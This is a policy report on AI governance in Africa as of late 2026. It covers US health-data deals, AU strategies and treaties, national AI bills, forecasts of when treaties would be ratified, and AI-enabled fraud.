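The United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in early 2025 and then began to negotiate health aid with each country separately. These talks have put more pressure on African data rules than any treaty has. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that more than 30 countries worldwide have signed agreements since December 2025, worth a total of $20 billion. All three write for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has a motive to present American aid badly, but the American outlet ProPublica has reported similar demands.

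Uganda signed its agreement with the United States on 10 December 2025. Lerner and Barry-Jester (2026), in *Digital Colonialism*, report that Uganda will receive $1.7 billion over five years, which is less than the United States gave before, and that the amount will fall each year. In return, American officials get direct access to nine Ugandan health data systems for seven years, two years longer than the funding. The US government says the data will be aggregated and anonymised, but one of the nine systems manages individual patients' medical records, so that assurance depends heavily on how the access works in practice.

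Ghana refused a proposed deal with the United States in April 2026. The deal offered five years of support and asked for 25 years of health records, You et al. report. Arnold Kavaarpuo, head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission, said the deal would have let ten American bodies use the data without prior approval from Ghana. He also objected that it covered the design of the data systems as well as their contents. Zimbabwe had withdrawn from its talks in February, calling the terms "asymmetrical" and complaining that it would have to share biological samples and data with no guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines or treatments. Zambia shelved its agreement in May after Washington asked it to sign a critical minerals pact at the same time.

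Kenya accepted an agreement in which the United States promised about $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya promised about $850 million, roughly a third of the total. Opponents sued within weeks, and the High Court suspended the agreement. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026, and a final ruling was due at the end of October.

National institutions led the visible resistance to the deals. Ghana's objections relied on its 2012 Data Protection Act and a regulator willing to speak publicly, and opponents in Kenya went to court. Ghana is a party to the Malabo Convention and could have drawn support from Article 14, which limits transfers of personal data to non-AU countries that lack adequate protection. Uganda and Kenya were not parties in July 2024, so their citizens could not invoke the Convention against the deals.

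A memorandum between two governments can take effect far faster than a treaty, because ministers can often sign it without a vote in parliament. Cullinan's *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (2026) describes secret terms, opaque procurement and large sums that the US Congress approved but officials did not spend. Public Citizen, a campaign group, has been collecting the texts of the agreements (*U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*). allAfrica's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) raises the concern that Washington is using health aid to gain access to natural resources and sensitive data.

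The sums help explain why so many governments signed. Uganda's agreement alone is worth far more than everything the EU and the Council of Europe spent on GLACY+ worldwide in eight years. A health minister who needs HIV drugs next year has much less room to refuse than a justice minister considering a cybercrime treaty.

### Digital empires and the AU's own priorities

In *Digital Empires*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford identifies three centres of digital power. Private companies lead in the American model, the state directs industry in the Chinese model, and the European model relies mainly on regulation. Each spreads its rules because other countries depend on its markets, platforms or infrastructure. This account fits much of the African record, including the health agreements and the AU's own treaty, the Malabo Convention, whose limit on automated decisions closely resembles a rule in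 the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) accepts that legal influence follows these material ties but argues that the model makes everyone else look like a recipient. Spiniello suggests that African states could use the AU's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, together with the Malabo Convention and the AU's data policy framework, to agree on their priorities before global negotiations reach the final stage.

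Okolo and Raji provide evidence for this view. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by how dangerous their uses are, while the AU strategy groups the kinds of harm AI can cause, including environmental damage and threats to African values. The two texts share some language, but the strategy emphasises mining, electronic waste and water supply, problems that are not central to the EU's law. However, the strategy is soft law, so it shows what the AU wants more clearly than what it can obtain.

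The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, gave African states another place to press such priorities. Governments met companies, academics, civil society groups and technical experts, and the organisers wanted to involve countries with less AI capacity that have had little say so far. Spiniello warns that even when participation is broad, a few countries can still control the infrastructure, the agenda and the concepts under discussion. The Dialogue also cannot make binding rules, so taking part gives states less influence than negotiating a treaty would.

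Algeria chaired the negotiations for the UN cybercrime treaty, Egypt and Nigeria were among the vice-chairs, and African governments formed a group to coordinate their positions. African states make up about a quarter of the treaty's signatories, close to their share of UN membership. They had far more say over this treaty than over the Budapest Convention, but they were still negotiating largely over other states' proposals. The text originated with Russia and borrows most of its definitions from the Budapest Convention.

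## What AI rules does Africa have at the end of 2026?

Most of Africa's AI rules are advisory. The African Union has an AI strategy, 52 countries have signed a declaration and a growing number of governments have published national plans, but no African state appears to have a general AI act in force. The binding rules that apply to AI come mainly from broader laws on personal data, banking, telecoms and cybercrime. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, 79.5 per cent of AI governance indicators in Africa have no legal framework behind them (Le360, *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns*, 2026).

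The table sorts the main instruments by legal status.

| Status | Instrument | Who it covers | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Malabo Convention, Article 14 | Parties to the Convention | Limits decisions about people based solely on automated processing |
| Binding | National data protection laws | About 45 countries | Rules for the personal data that AI systems use |
| Binding | Nigeria's anti-money-laundering standards | Financial institutions in Nigeria | Yearly independent checks of AI models |
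| Adopted, not in force | Digital Trade Protocol | States that ratify it | A duty to develop rules for emerging technologies |
| Proposed | Kenya's AI Bill 2026 | Kenya | An AI commissioner, risk classes, rules on deepfakes |
| Proposed | Several Nigerian bills | Nigeria | An AI regulator and duties for AI providers |
| Proposed | ECOWAS AI governance framework | 12 member states | Not yet written |
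| Advisory | Continental AI Strategy | All 55 AU members | Priorities for 2025 to 2030 |
| Advisory | Africa Declaration on AI | 52 signatories | A fund, a council and seven priorities |
| Advisory | Francophone AI guidelines | Six West African countries | Principles for national policies |

### Binding rules that already reach AI

Nigeria shows how much a government can regulate AI without an AI act. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) reports that the country's 2023 data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and to have a human reconsider them. A directive that took effect in September 2025 also requires organisations that use AI to process personal data to test their tools in low-risk settings first, monitor them after deployment, and stop using them if they cannot reduce the risks enough.

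Other Nigerian regulators have added rules for their own sectors. Federal bodies need approval from the National Information Technology Development Agency to buy AI-enabled systems worth 10 million naira (about $6,500) or more. The telecoms regulator's Internet Code of Practice, due to apply from August 2026, requires internet providers to notify the regulator before deploying AI that affects network management or customers.

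The central bank's rules are the most demanding. From March 2028, banks, mobile money operators and payment companies must use automated systems to monitor transactions and detect fraud. Independent reviewers must check any AI models in these systems every year for accuracy, fairness, bias and declining performance. This legal duty to evaluate AI covers only the tools that institutions use against fraud, not those that criminals use to commit it.

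These rules mostly apply to organisations that use AI. A foreign company that develops a general-purpose model is subject to the data protection law if it processes Nigerians' personal data, but no Nigerian rule requires it to test what its model could help a criminal do.

The Digital Trade Protocol would create a wider duty by requiring its parties to develop governance frameworks for the ethical, trusted, safe and responsible use of emerging technologies. Buza and Taha report that Nigeria ratified it in November 2025, which seems to conflict with Africa Intelligence's report that the free trade area's main protocols had no ratifications by September 2026. Both reports can be right if Nigeria has not yet deposited its instrument of ratification. Either way, the protocol is far from entering into force.

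### The Continental AI Strategy

The AU's Executive Council, which brings together foreign ministers, adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. It runs from 2025 to 2030 and has five focus areas:

- using AI to benefit African people, companies and public services
- reducing the risks of AI
- building infrastructure, skills, data and research
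- cooperating within Africa and with other regions
- attracting public and private investment.

None of the strategy's fifteen action areas calls for a treaty, but the first calls for an AI governance system and "regulations at regional and national levels", which would leave room for one. The strategy also proposes a "regional instrument" to guide the exchange of data for AI in line with the Malabo Convention. The word "guide" suggests another advisory text. No AU body appears to have formally proposed a binding AI agreement since.

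The AU's discussion of safety in the strategy is mostly about cyber security and misuse. It defines a safe and secure system as one that keeps out unauthorised people, does not leak data, and has operators who quickly find and contain any breach. An AI system could meet this definition and still give dangerous advice or treat people unfairly. The AU deals with bias elsewhere in the strategy, but it sets no comparable standard for how a system should behave.

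The strategy describes three kinds of threat from generative AI, citing a British government paper. Digital threats include cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images. Political threats come from synthetic media that erode trust in government, and physical threats come from AI built into critical infrastructure and military systems. The AU also warns that a system that wrongly predicts an attack could lead one side to raise its defences, which would alarm the other side and make an attack more likely.

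The proposed remedies are mostly institutional. The AU promises an expert group on peace and security, along with a centre of excellence and an annual conference on AI safety and security. It recommends that states update their cyber security strategies and their laws on child safety online. In the executive summary, it also asks states for "innovative and agile" regulation of advanced AI systems. The AU Commission is to lead Africa's part in global debates on the existential risks of AI. The safety section requires no tests and places no duties on AI developers.

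### What the first phase delivered

The first phase of the AU's strategy covers 2025 and 2026. The AU planned to use it to create governance frameworks, help states write national strategies, raise money, appoint an advisory board and designate centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the second phase, which includes the main projects, begins only in 2028. The strategy describes the first phase as the "beginning of all the activities", so the AU set itself modest goals for those two years.

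National strategies are the clearest sign of progress. The AU counted six in mid-2024, in Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Zimbabwe have since adopted a strategy, policy or roadmap. Some of these governments started work before the AU acted, so the AU's own strategy does not explain all of this progress. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* notes that most African countries still have no national strategy. At the end of November 2026, Gabon's officials and development partners had just reviewed a draft for 2026–2030 (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*).

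The AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, also set up an AI advisory group in 2024. The group has five members, one from each AU region, and its mandate runs to 2028. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* describes the group's work on governance, peace and security, which matches the promised expert group fairly closely. The Council discussed AI again on 16 April 2026 and acknowledged Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's "champion" for AI and digital health.

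The centre of excellence has moved more slowly. In April 2026 the Council was still suggesting that Africa establish one on AI, which implies that the AU had not yet designated the safety centre it had promised. In 2025 the AU Commission, Ethiopia's government and the Institute for Security Studies held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa with participants from more than 40 African countries. PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration* reports that the closing communiqué declared AI a strategic priority and promised joint work on data, computing power and skills. The dialogue covered regulation but was mainly about development, so it was not quite the annual safety conference described in the strategy.

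The AU has shown little progress on measurement or funding. It promised an African AI readiness index and a public dashboard to track each state's progress, but does not appear to have published either. MyJoyOnline's *African AI Governance Index launches first continental AI intelligence platform* describes a policy tracker launched by a private foundation. The foundation's director, Kwame Opoku, complained that the information had been scattered across 54 sources, many of them government websites and consultants' reports, which is a problem the AU dashboard would have solved.

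The strategy's passage on raising money includes no figure. The AU plans to write a financing strategy, set up a regional fund for responsible AI and hold two forums on finance by 2030. At the Addis Ababa dialogue, Lerato Mataboge, the AU commissioner for infrastructure and energy, still listed the funding gap as a critical obstacle. Mataboge added that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received more than 83 per cent of funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025.

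### The Kigali declaration and the Africa AI Council

The largest sum attached to any of these plans is the $60 billion Africa AI Fund. It was proposed in the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which governments signed at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. Munga (2026) reported in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* that the fund had yet to take off in July 2026. For comparison, the African Development Bank puts the continent's yearly shortfall in infrastructure finance at $68 billion to $100 billion.

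The declaration sets seven priorities: talent, data, computing infrastructure, innovation and markets, investment, governance, and coordination between institutions. Its signatories also agreed to align their national policies with the AU strategy. They planned an Africa AI Council to coordinate their work, but in their survey of regional initiatives as of July 2026, Buza and Taha record no rules or standards from it. Because the council is based on a declaration, it could in any case only advise governments.

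iAfrica (2026), reporting on a study by the Nairobi policy organisation the Lawyers Hub and the French development agency, puts the number of signatories at 52 of 54 African countries. The Malabo Convention collected 21 signatures in nine years. The difference probably has less to do with AI than with what a signature costs, because the declaration needs no parliamentary approval, changes no national law and does not oblige any government to pay into the fund.

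### The human rights commission and the Pan-African Parliament

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights monitors the African Charter, a human rights treaty that binds every AU member except Morocco. In 2021, the Commission decided to study how AI and robotics affect rights under the Charter. It later invited public comments on a draft, as the Centre for Human Rights' *Have your say* announced. The resulting *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) took about four years to produce.

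The Commission has since moved on to more specific subjects. In March 2025 it asked one of its special rapporteurs to draft guidelines to help states monitor technology companies on the accuracy of online information, including the use of AI in fact-checking. In separate draft guidelines from April 2026 on access to data, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (2026) argues that existing access-to-information laws cannot cope with the volume and complexity of data, much of which private companies control. It cites AI and automated decisions as part of the reason for new guidelines.

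None of these texts is binding in itself, but they could have some legal effect because the Commission can draw on its own guidelines when it interprets the Charter in complaints against states. A person harmed by a government's AI system could in principle complain under the Charter without waiting for an AI treaty, although the Commission can only make recommendations.

The Pan-African Parliament has done less. Its members warned in July 2025 that Africa risked a new form of digital colonialism unless it took control of AI and data (New Vision, *Pan-African Parliament calls for urgent AI safeguards, data sovereignty*, 2025). During the same session, the Zimbabwean legislator Tafanana Zhou urged the parliament to write a model AI law for states to copy (Maponga, *Zim legislator urges PAP to develop AI model law*). A year later the parliament launched three model laws, but they covered gender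 equality, labour migration and soil management (MyJoyOnline, 2026). An AI model law would not bind anyone, but it would be useful to a ministry with few lawyers.

### West African and francophone frameworks

Six countries (Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mali and Senegal) have adopted Guidelines for Ethical, Inclusive and Responsible Artificial Intelligence. *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Niyel led the work and announced the result on 6 July 2026, alongside the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry funded the project.

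Senior officials from the governments' digital ministries took part in drafting the guidelines. AI4D's *Six French-speaking African countries adopt a common framework* describes seven principles, including transparency, human rights and digital sovereignty, and five pillars: data governance, inclusion, training, local innovation and regional cooperation. Senegal later submitted the guidelines to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. Senegal's summary, in ITU's *Guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible artificial intelligence in French-speaking Africa* (2026), calls them both a "reference framework" and a "common regulatory framework". The first term is more accurate, because neither account mentions any obligation, enforcement body or ratification.

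Parliaments in these countries have only begun to consider legislation. In September 2026 Niyel brought members of parliament from Benin, Burkina Faso and Senegal to Dakar to compare their laws with regional frameworks and identify gaps. allAfrica's *Des parlementaires africains réfléchissent à la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) quotes Aliou Sène, who chairs the communication committee of Senegal's National Assembly, as saying that legislators must understand AI before they regulate it.

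In January 2026, ECOWAS adopted a resolution to develop its own regional AI governance framework, which would deal with biased algorithms, job losses and false information. ECOWAS could make the framework a binding supplementary act or leave it as guidance. Burkina Faso and Mali left the bloc in 2025, so even a binding act would not cover them. The francophone guidelines include both countries, which is one advantage of a text with no legal force.

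La Francophonie, the international organisation of French-speaking countries, has held its first Forum on Digital Governance in Geneva. Whitehead (2026), in *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum*, sees the forum as adding a language-based layer to African AI governance. The forum makes no rules, so for now it mainly adds meetings for the same few officials.

In East Africa, the East African Community has adopted a regional AI fund and a coordination framework, according to iAfrica.

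### Six national positions

None of the six countries in the table appears to have an AI act in force. The last column lists each country's main data protection regulator, which can already act when an AI system misuses personal data.

| Country | Strategy or policy | AI bill | Data protection regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | AI Strategy 2025–2030 | AI Bill 2026 | Office of the Data Protection Commissioner |
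| Nigeria | National AI Strategy 2025–2029 | Several, pending in July 2026 | Nigeria Data Protection Commission |
| South Africa | Draft withdrawn in April 2026 | None known | Information Regulator |
| Egypt | AI strategy 2025–2030 and governance framework | Unclear | Personal Data Protection Centre |
| Rwanda | National AI Policy, 2023 | Unclear | National Cyber Security Authority |
| Morocco | Morocco AI 2030 roadmap | Reportedly in preparation | National data protection commission (CNDP) |

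**Kenya** has the most developed single bill. The Senate received it in February 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Regulatory Gap Africa Can No Longer Ignore*. The bill would create an Office of the AI Commissioner and sort AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. It also deals with deepfakes and would penalise harmful AI-generated content. According to the Lawyers Hub study, the bill will be credible only if the commissioner has proper funding from the first day. That concern is fair, given how much Kenya's data regulator depends on the Treasury. A separate government policy on AI and emerging technologies was still out for public consultation in July 2026.

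**Nigeria** has many overlapping AI bills. One in the Senate would create a National AI Commission and one in the House of Representatives would create a National AI Regulatory Authority, so the National Assembly would presumably have to choose between them. A third would set rules for developing and using AI. A fourth would amend copyright law to ban using AI replicas of a performer's voice or likeness commercially without written consent, or in any way meant to mislead the public. It is one of the few African proposals aimed directly at deepfakes, but it covers only performers, so it would not help an ordinary person whose voice a fraudster had cloned.

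The Nigerian bill with the most press coverage is the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which includes provisions on supervised testing of new technologies. Africa Briefing's *Nigeria set to pass sweeping AI rules* described the country as "on the verge" of passing it. The bill had its first reading in both chambers in July 2024, and Buza and Taha still list it as under consideration two years later.

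**South Africa** has neither an AI strategy nor an AI policy. The cabinet received a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the government published it in the official gazette. The government withdrew the draft in April after readers found academic and legal references that an AI system had made up. Its failure to check the references suggests limited capacity even in a government with more lawyers and researchers than almost any other in Africa. As of July 2026, South Africa still had not adopted a strategy.

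**Egypt, Rwanda and Morocco** rely on policies so far. Egypt replaced its 2021 strategy with a new one for 2025–2030 and added a governance framework. Rwanda's policy aims to make the country Africa's "AI lab" through skills, data and wider use of AI in government. The main priorities in the AU's summary of that policy include responsible use but not advanced models or criminal misuse. AlgeriaTech lists Morocco and Angola as developing dedicated AI legislation.

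African countries' commitments on the most advanced AI systems come from summits held outside the continent. In November 2023, at Britain's AI safety summit, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, a promise to cooperate on the risks of the most capable models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they agreed to help develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI that helps someone make biological or chemical weapons or that evades human oversight. Neither text is binding, and none of the three countries has a law requiring developers to report when a model crosses such a threshold.

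## What does the treaty record predict for a binding African AI agreement?

If an African AI convention needed fifteen ratifications and gathered them as slowly as the Malabo Convention did, it would enter into force about 107 months after adoption. A convention that the AU Assembly adopted in January 2028 would therefore take effect around December 2036. Nobody appears to have started negotiating such a treaty, so the forecast depends on when the Assembly could adopt a text and which earlier treaty's ratification pace it would follow.

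### The arithmetic

The table uses the record of three AU treaties to estimate when an AI convention adopted in January 2028 would take effect. Each figure is the number of months from adoption to the deposit that would have met the threshold, plus the thirty days that all three treaties require before they take effect.

| Pace | With fifteen ratifications | With ten ratifications |
|---|---|---|
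| Malabo Convention | 107 months (December 2036) | 82 months (November 2034) |
| African Medicines Agency treaty | 33 months (October 2030) | 24 to 33 months (during 2030) |
| Free trade agreement | 12 months (January 2029) | Under 12 months (by January 2029) |

The free trade agreement actually needed 22 ratifications and took 14 months, which would put the AI convention in force in March 2029.

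A threshold of ten ratifications would have brought the Malabo Convention into force 25 months sooner, since the African Union received the tenth deposit, Zambia's, in March 2021. It would have brought the medicines treaty into force at most nine months sooner and the free trade agreement only slightly sooner, because their ratifications came in quick succession. A lower threshold also makes it easier for a treaty to take effect without the countries that matter most. The continent's economic powers were still outside the medicines treaty after it entered into force, as Health Policy Watch's *Thirty African Countries Now Back Africa Medicines Agency Treaty* reported. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa attract most of the funding for African AI start-ups, so an AI convention without them would cover little of the industry.

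The two fast treaties, on medicines and free trade, had help that an AI convention may not get. The AU appointed a special envoy, Michel Sidibé, who campaigned for the medicines treaty, according to the Brazzaville Foundation's *The Treaty Establishing the African Medicines Agency Enters into Force*. Most of that treaty's early ratifications came during the pandemic. For the free trade agreement, the heads of state adopted an incomplete text and told governments to sign and ratify it immediately. tralac's *The AfCFTA Agreement is in force* explains that the agreement therefore took effect before anyone could implement it.

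*The 'Flexibility' Standard in the African Union*, published in 2021, found that only 34 of 70 AU treaties had enough ratifications to take effect. Among treaties adopted since 2000 with a recorded date of entry into force, the median wait was 37 months. Together, these figures suggest that about a quarter of AU treaties take effect within roughly three years and about half eventually do. This estimate is crude because the two samples differ and some of the 36 treaties without enough ratifications were probably still new.

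An AI convention that offered its parties no special benefit would probably have a lower than average chance of entering into force in its early years. A reasonable forecast for one adopted in January 2028 is a 15 per cent chance of entering into force by early 2031 and about a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2036.

January 2028 is also an optimistic date for adoption. The AU's convention on ending violence against women and girls took two years from the Assembly's mandate in February 2023 to adoption in February 2025, a year later than the Assembly had asked. Kanhiya (2025), in *AUCEVAWG*, considers even that pace too hasty. The Malabo Convention was adopted 53 months after the 2010 summit that took up the subject. If the Assembly ordered an AI treaty in February 2027, adoption at those two speeds would come in February 2029 or July 2031. If ratification then took as long as Malabo's, the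 treaty would take effect in January 2038 or June 2040. The chance that the Assembly adopts a binding AI treaty by the end of 2028 is probably below 5 per cent.

Even after an AI agreement entered into force, its parties would have to pass national laws. Namibia was still doing so seven years after it joined the Malabo Convention.

### The pace of AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of software task they can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is the time a skilled person would need for the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

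AI models could complete tasks of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, though on a newer and harder set of tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Those 20 months are shorter than the 26 months the Malabo Convention waited for a country to deposit the first ratification.

We can't predict what AI will be able to do in 2036 from this trend. It could slow or speed up, and it covers software work, which is only loosely related to the fraud and impersonation that worry African governments. But AI is changing faster than governments ratify treaties, which is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a treaty. A convention that named particular models or tests would probably be out of date before fifteen governments had ratified it. The Malabo Convention's limit on automated decisions and its ban on computer-generated child abuse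 images have lasted better because they describe harms rather than the technology that causes them.

### Reasons an AI treaty might move faster

African leaders have given AI far more attention than they gave the Malabo Convention. In February 2026 the Assembly named a champion for AI and made air transport and new technologies the AU's theme for 2027. That April, Algeria's start-ups minister called for a continental AI governance framework (APS, *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework*, 2026). Algeria had not joined the Malabo Convention by July 2024, so its support for a framework may not extend to ratifying a treaty.

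The AU has been careful not to commit to a treaty. The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) asks the AU Commission to speed up work on an African AI fund and to finish a common African position on AI. On rules, it only "advocates" the gradual development of "frameworks/charter". Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism* reads this as "frameworks or charters", which could mean binding or advisory texts. The communiqué also ties these texts to the laws of war and to meaningful human control, the principle that people should keep real authority over the use of force. A charter written for that purpose might do little for victims of civilian harms such as voice-cloning fraud.

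Few African states have AI laws yet, so a treaty could also shape national laws before they diverge. But the Malabo Convention had much the same advantage. Fewer than ten African countries had a working data protection authority in 2015, compared with 39 now, according to iAfrica. Governments wrote their own laws after 2014, and in Kenya the belief that its own law was better than the Convention later became a reason not to join. Kenya and Nigeria already have AI bills before their parliaments, so an AI treaty could face the same objection well before 2036.

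A narrower text would avoid some of the Malabo Convention's problems because fewer ministries would have to approve it. But the road safety charter and the 2024 nationality protocol are narrow too, and neither moved quickly.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights prefers a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves the detail to later protocols. It proposes starting with declarations, then a model law, before the convention. A civil society submission on the draft study, published by the non-profit law group ICNL, objects that the study's findings do not support its recommendations, including this one. Governments still have no text to negotiate more than five years after the Commission ordered the study in ACHPR's *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021). Each protocol would also need its own ratifications, which have been hard to get for the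 free trade area's later protocols.

### Reasons it might be just as slow

Most states are less ready to enforce AI rules than they were to enforce cybercrime law. INTERPOL found that few African police forces have forensic staff who understand AI-driven threats. No African country appears to have a dedicated AI regulator in operation. Nobody could give a finance minister a reliable estimate of what ratifying would cost.

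An AI treaty would also have more competitors than the Malabo Convention did. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental group with 16 members, launched an AI treaty in Kuwait in February 2026. African Eye Report's *5th General Assembly* lists Ghana, The Gambia, Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria among the countries the treaty is meant to serve. The Council of Europe's AI convention will open to African states once it takes effect, and ECOWAS plans its own framework. Rival treaties explain little of the Malabo Convention's delay, so they should carry little weight in a prediction about AI. They could matter more this time, though, because they are arriving before African governments have a draft of their own.

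The most serious similarity is that nobody has identified what a government would gain by joining. A state can copy good AI rules into its own law without a treaty, as many states did with data protection. The AU could change this by reserving something valuable for states that join, such as money from the planned AI fund. That might speed up ratification, but the fund has yet to get going, and this condition could exclude the governments that most need help.

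The Malabo Convention is a better guide than the free trade agreement. Political attention is the strongest reason to expect an AI agreement to move faster than Malabo did, and it is why the odds of entry into force by 2036 are as high as even. If the agreement offered its parties a real benefit, the forecast should be closer to the 33 months the medicines treaty took to enter into force.

### Five forms an agreement could take

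The forms differ in how soon they apply and whom they bind. The table gives a precedent for each.

| Form | When it applies | Whom it binds | Precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | After enough ratifications | States that ratify | Convention on ending violence against women and girls, 2025 | First ratification after 16 months |
| Protocol or amendment | After enough ratifications | States that ratify | Pan-African Parliament protocol, 2014 | 15 of 28 ratifications after ten years |
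| Model law | When a parliament copies it | Nobody until then | Model Law on Access to Information, 2013 | Under review after twelve years |
| Act of a regional economic community | On or soon after adoption | All members of the bloc | ECOWAS data protection act, 2010 | Slow and uneven national laws |
| Strategy with peer review | On adoption | Nobody | African Peer Review Mechanism, 2003 | Useful warnings that governments can ignore |

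An AI convention would have the widest reach because it would let the AU set duties for the whole continent, but states have ratified AU treaties at very different speeds. The Gambia's parliament approved the AU convention on violence against women on 10 June 2026, making it the first country to ratify, according to allAfrica's *Gambia Makes History As First African Nation to Ratify AU Convention* (2026). At the same point after adoption, the Malabo Convention had no ratifications, while the free trade agreement already had all 22 it needed to enter into force.

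Fast drafting left flaws in the treaty. Kanhiya points out that the preamble gives the wrong date for the Assembly's mandate and that the text does not define terms such as "African values". The drafters also left almost no record of their debates, which courts could have used to interpret unclear provisions. The treaty has no dedicated monitoring body, and states can start to amend it only after fifteen have ratified it. An AI convention written in a hurry could have the same flaws, and they would matter more because AI changes so quickly.

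**A protocol or amendment to the Malabo Convention** could be harder to bring into force than a new treaty, even though the Convention is already in force. An amendment would need fifteen ratifications, so unless more states joined, almost every existing party would have to approve the AI rules. A separate protocol could have a lower threshold or admit other states, but the Pan-African Parliament protocol is a discouraging precedent, with little more than half the ratifications it needed after ten years.

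A model law is much quicker than a treaty because no state has to ratify it. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted its model law on access to information in 2013. Kenya passed an access law in 2016 and Ghana in 2019, but both were already debating bills before the model law existed, so its influence is hard to judge. In July 2025 the Commission ordered a one-year study to prepare an update for the digital era, according to Media Rights Agenda's *ACHPR Initiates Study Preparatory to Updating Model Law on Access to Information*. Twelve years is a long wait, but the Commission could start the update with a single resolution, without approval from fifteen governments.

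**An act of a regional economic community** is the only one of the five that can be both quick and binding. The ECOWAS data protection act of 2010 needed no ratification, but Nigeria didn't pass its own law until 2023, and Liberia and Sierra Leone were still working on bills in early 2026. An ECOWAS act on AI could take just as long to reach national courts, though it would give citizens and campaigners a legal duty to cite in the meantime.

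This option is not available everywhere. The East African Community has a legislative assembly whose acts bind its members once their heads of state assent. SADC, the southern African bloc, usually makes binding rules through protocols that its members must ratify, so South Africa would again face a wait for ratifications.

**Peer review** would add outside scrutiny to the AU's existing AI strategy. In the African Peer Review Mechanism, governments volunteer to assess their own record, host a visiting team and then discuss its findings with other heads of state. The AU still uses the mechanism. The *Communiqué of the 1349th meeting of the AU PSC* (2026) records that the Peace and Security Council held its fifth joint retreat with the mechanism in April 2026, on governance and early warning.

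In 2007 the African Peer Review Mechanism's report on South Africa warned of rising hostility towards African migrants. President Thabo Mbeki rejected the finding, and attacks the next year killed more than 60 people. Reviewers might be equally good at spotting a country with no plan for election deepfakes, but its government would be equally free to ignore them. The AU already plans to review its AI strategy in 2027 and could try peer review of national AI policies then with little extra effort. Governments that signed the Africa Declaration on AI also proposed a platform for sharing policy tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*, and reviewers could publish their findings there.

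These options can be combined. A model law followed by binding regional acts could put AI rules in place in West and East Africa years before a continental convention is likely to take effect. Egypt, Morocco and South Africa would have to act through their own parliaments.

### What would show the forecast wrong by 2028

Four developments by the end of 2028 would be strong evidence that the forecast is too slow:

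- The Assembly adopts a binding AI treaty. Even with a mandate in February 2027, that would mean drafting it faster than the convention on violence against women.
- If it adopts one in January 2028, at least five states deposit their ratifications by that December. At the same age the Malabo Convention had none, the medicines treaty had one and the free trade agreement had fifteen.
- The convention on violence against women reaches fifteen deposits. It will be 46 months old, an age at which the Malabo Convention had two, and it offers its parties little more.
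- The Digital Trade Protocol reaches fifteen deposits. The Malabo Convention had four at the same age.

The last two would show that AU states now ratify treaties faster than they did after 2014, even if the AU has not started on an AI treaty. More declarations, or more signatures on the existing one, would be little evidence of willingness to ratify, because the text that 52 countries have already signed is not binding.

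The forecast could also be too hopeful. If the Assembly has not ordered a draft by its February 2028 summit, adoption would come after February 2030 even if drafting took only two years. The agreement would then enter into force in 2039 or later if it took as long as the Malabo Convention did.

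## Which harms from AI are African states exposed to?

African police report fraud more than any other AI harm. Criminals use cloned voices, fake videos and machine-written messages to persuade people to hand over money. People have also used AI to make election propaganda, and some governments use it to watch their own citizens. There is good evidence that these harms occur, but little evidence of how often. The two statistics that journalists quote most, on AI's share of cybercrime and on total losses, are misleading.

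### Exposure and vulnerability

A country's exposure is how much criminals can reach online, including phones, bank accounts, public records and power grids, while its vulnerability is how poorly those things are protected. Africa's exposure has grown quickly. INTERPOL counts more than 1.1 billion mobile subscriptions, about 570 million internet users and over $1.1 trillion in digital transactions in 2025.

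South Africa is probably the most exposed country. It accounted for almost 40 per cent of the phishing attempts that one security company detected in Africa, and for 92 per cent of another's detections of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. But security companies mostly see attacks on the networks they monitor. Cabo Verde, with about half a million people, had nearly three times as many ransomware detections as Nigeria, which probably reflects who buys security software more than whom criminals attack.

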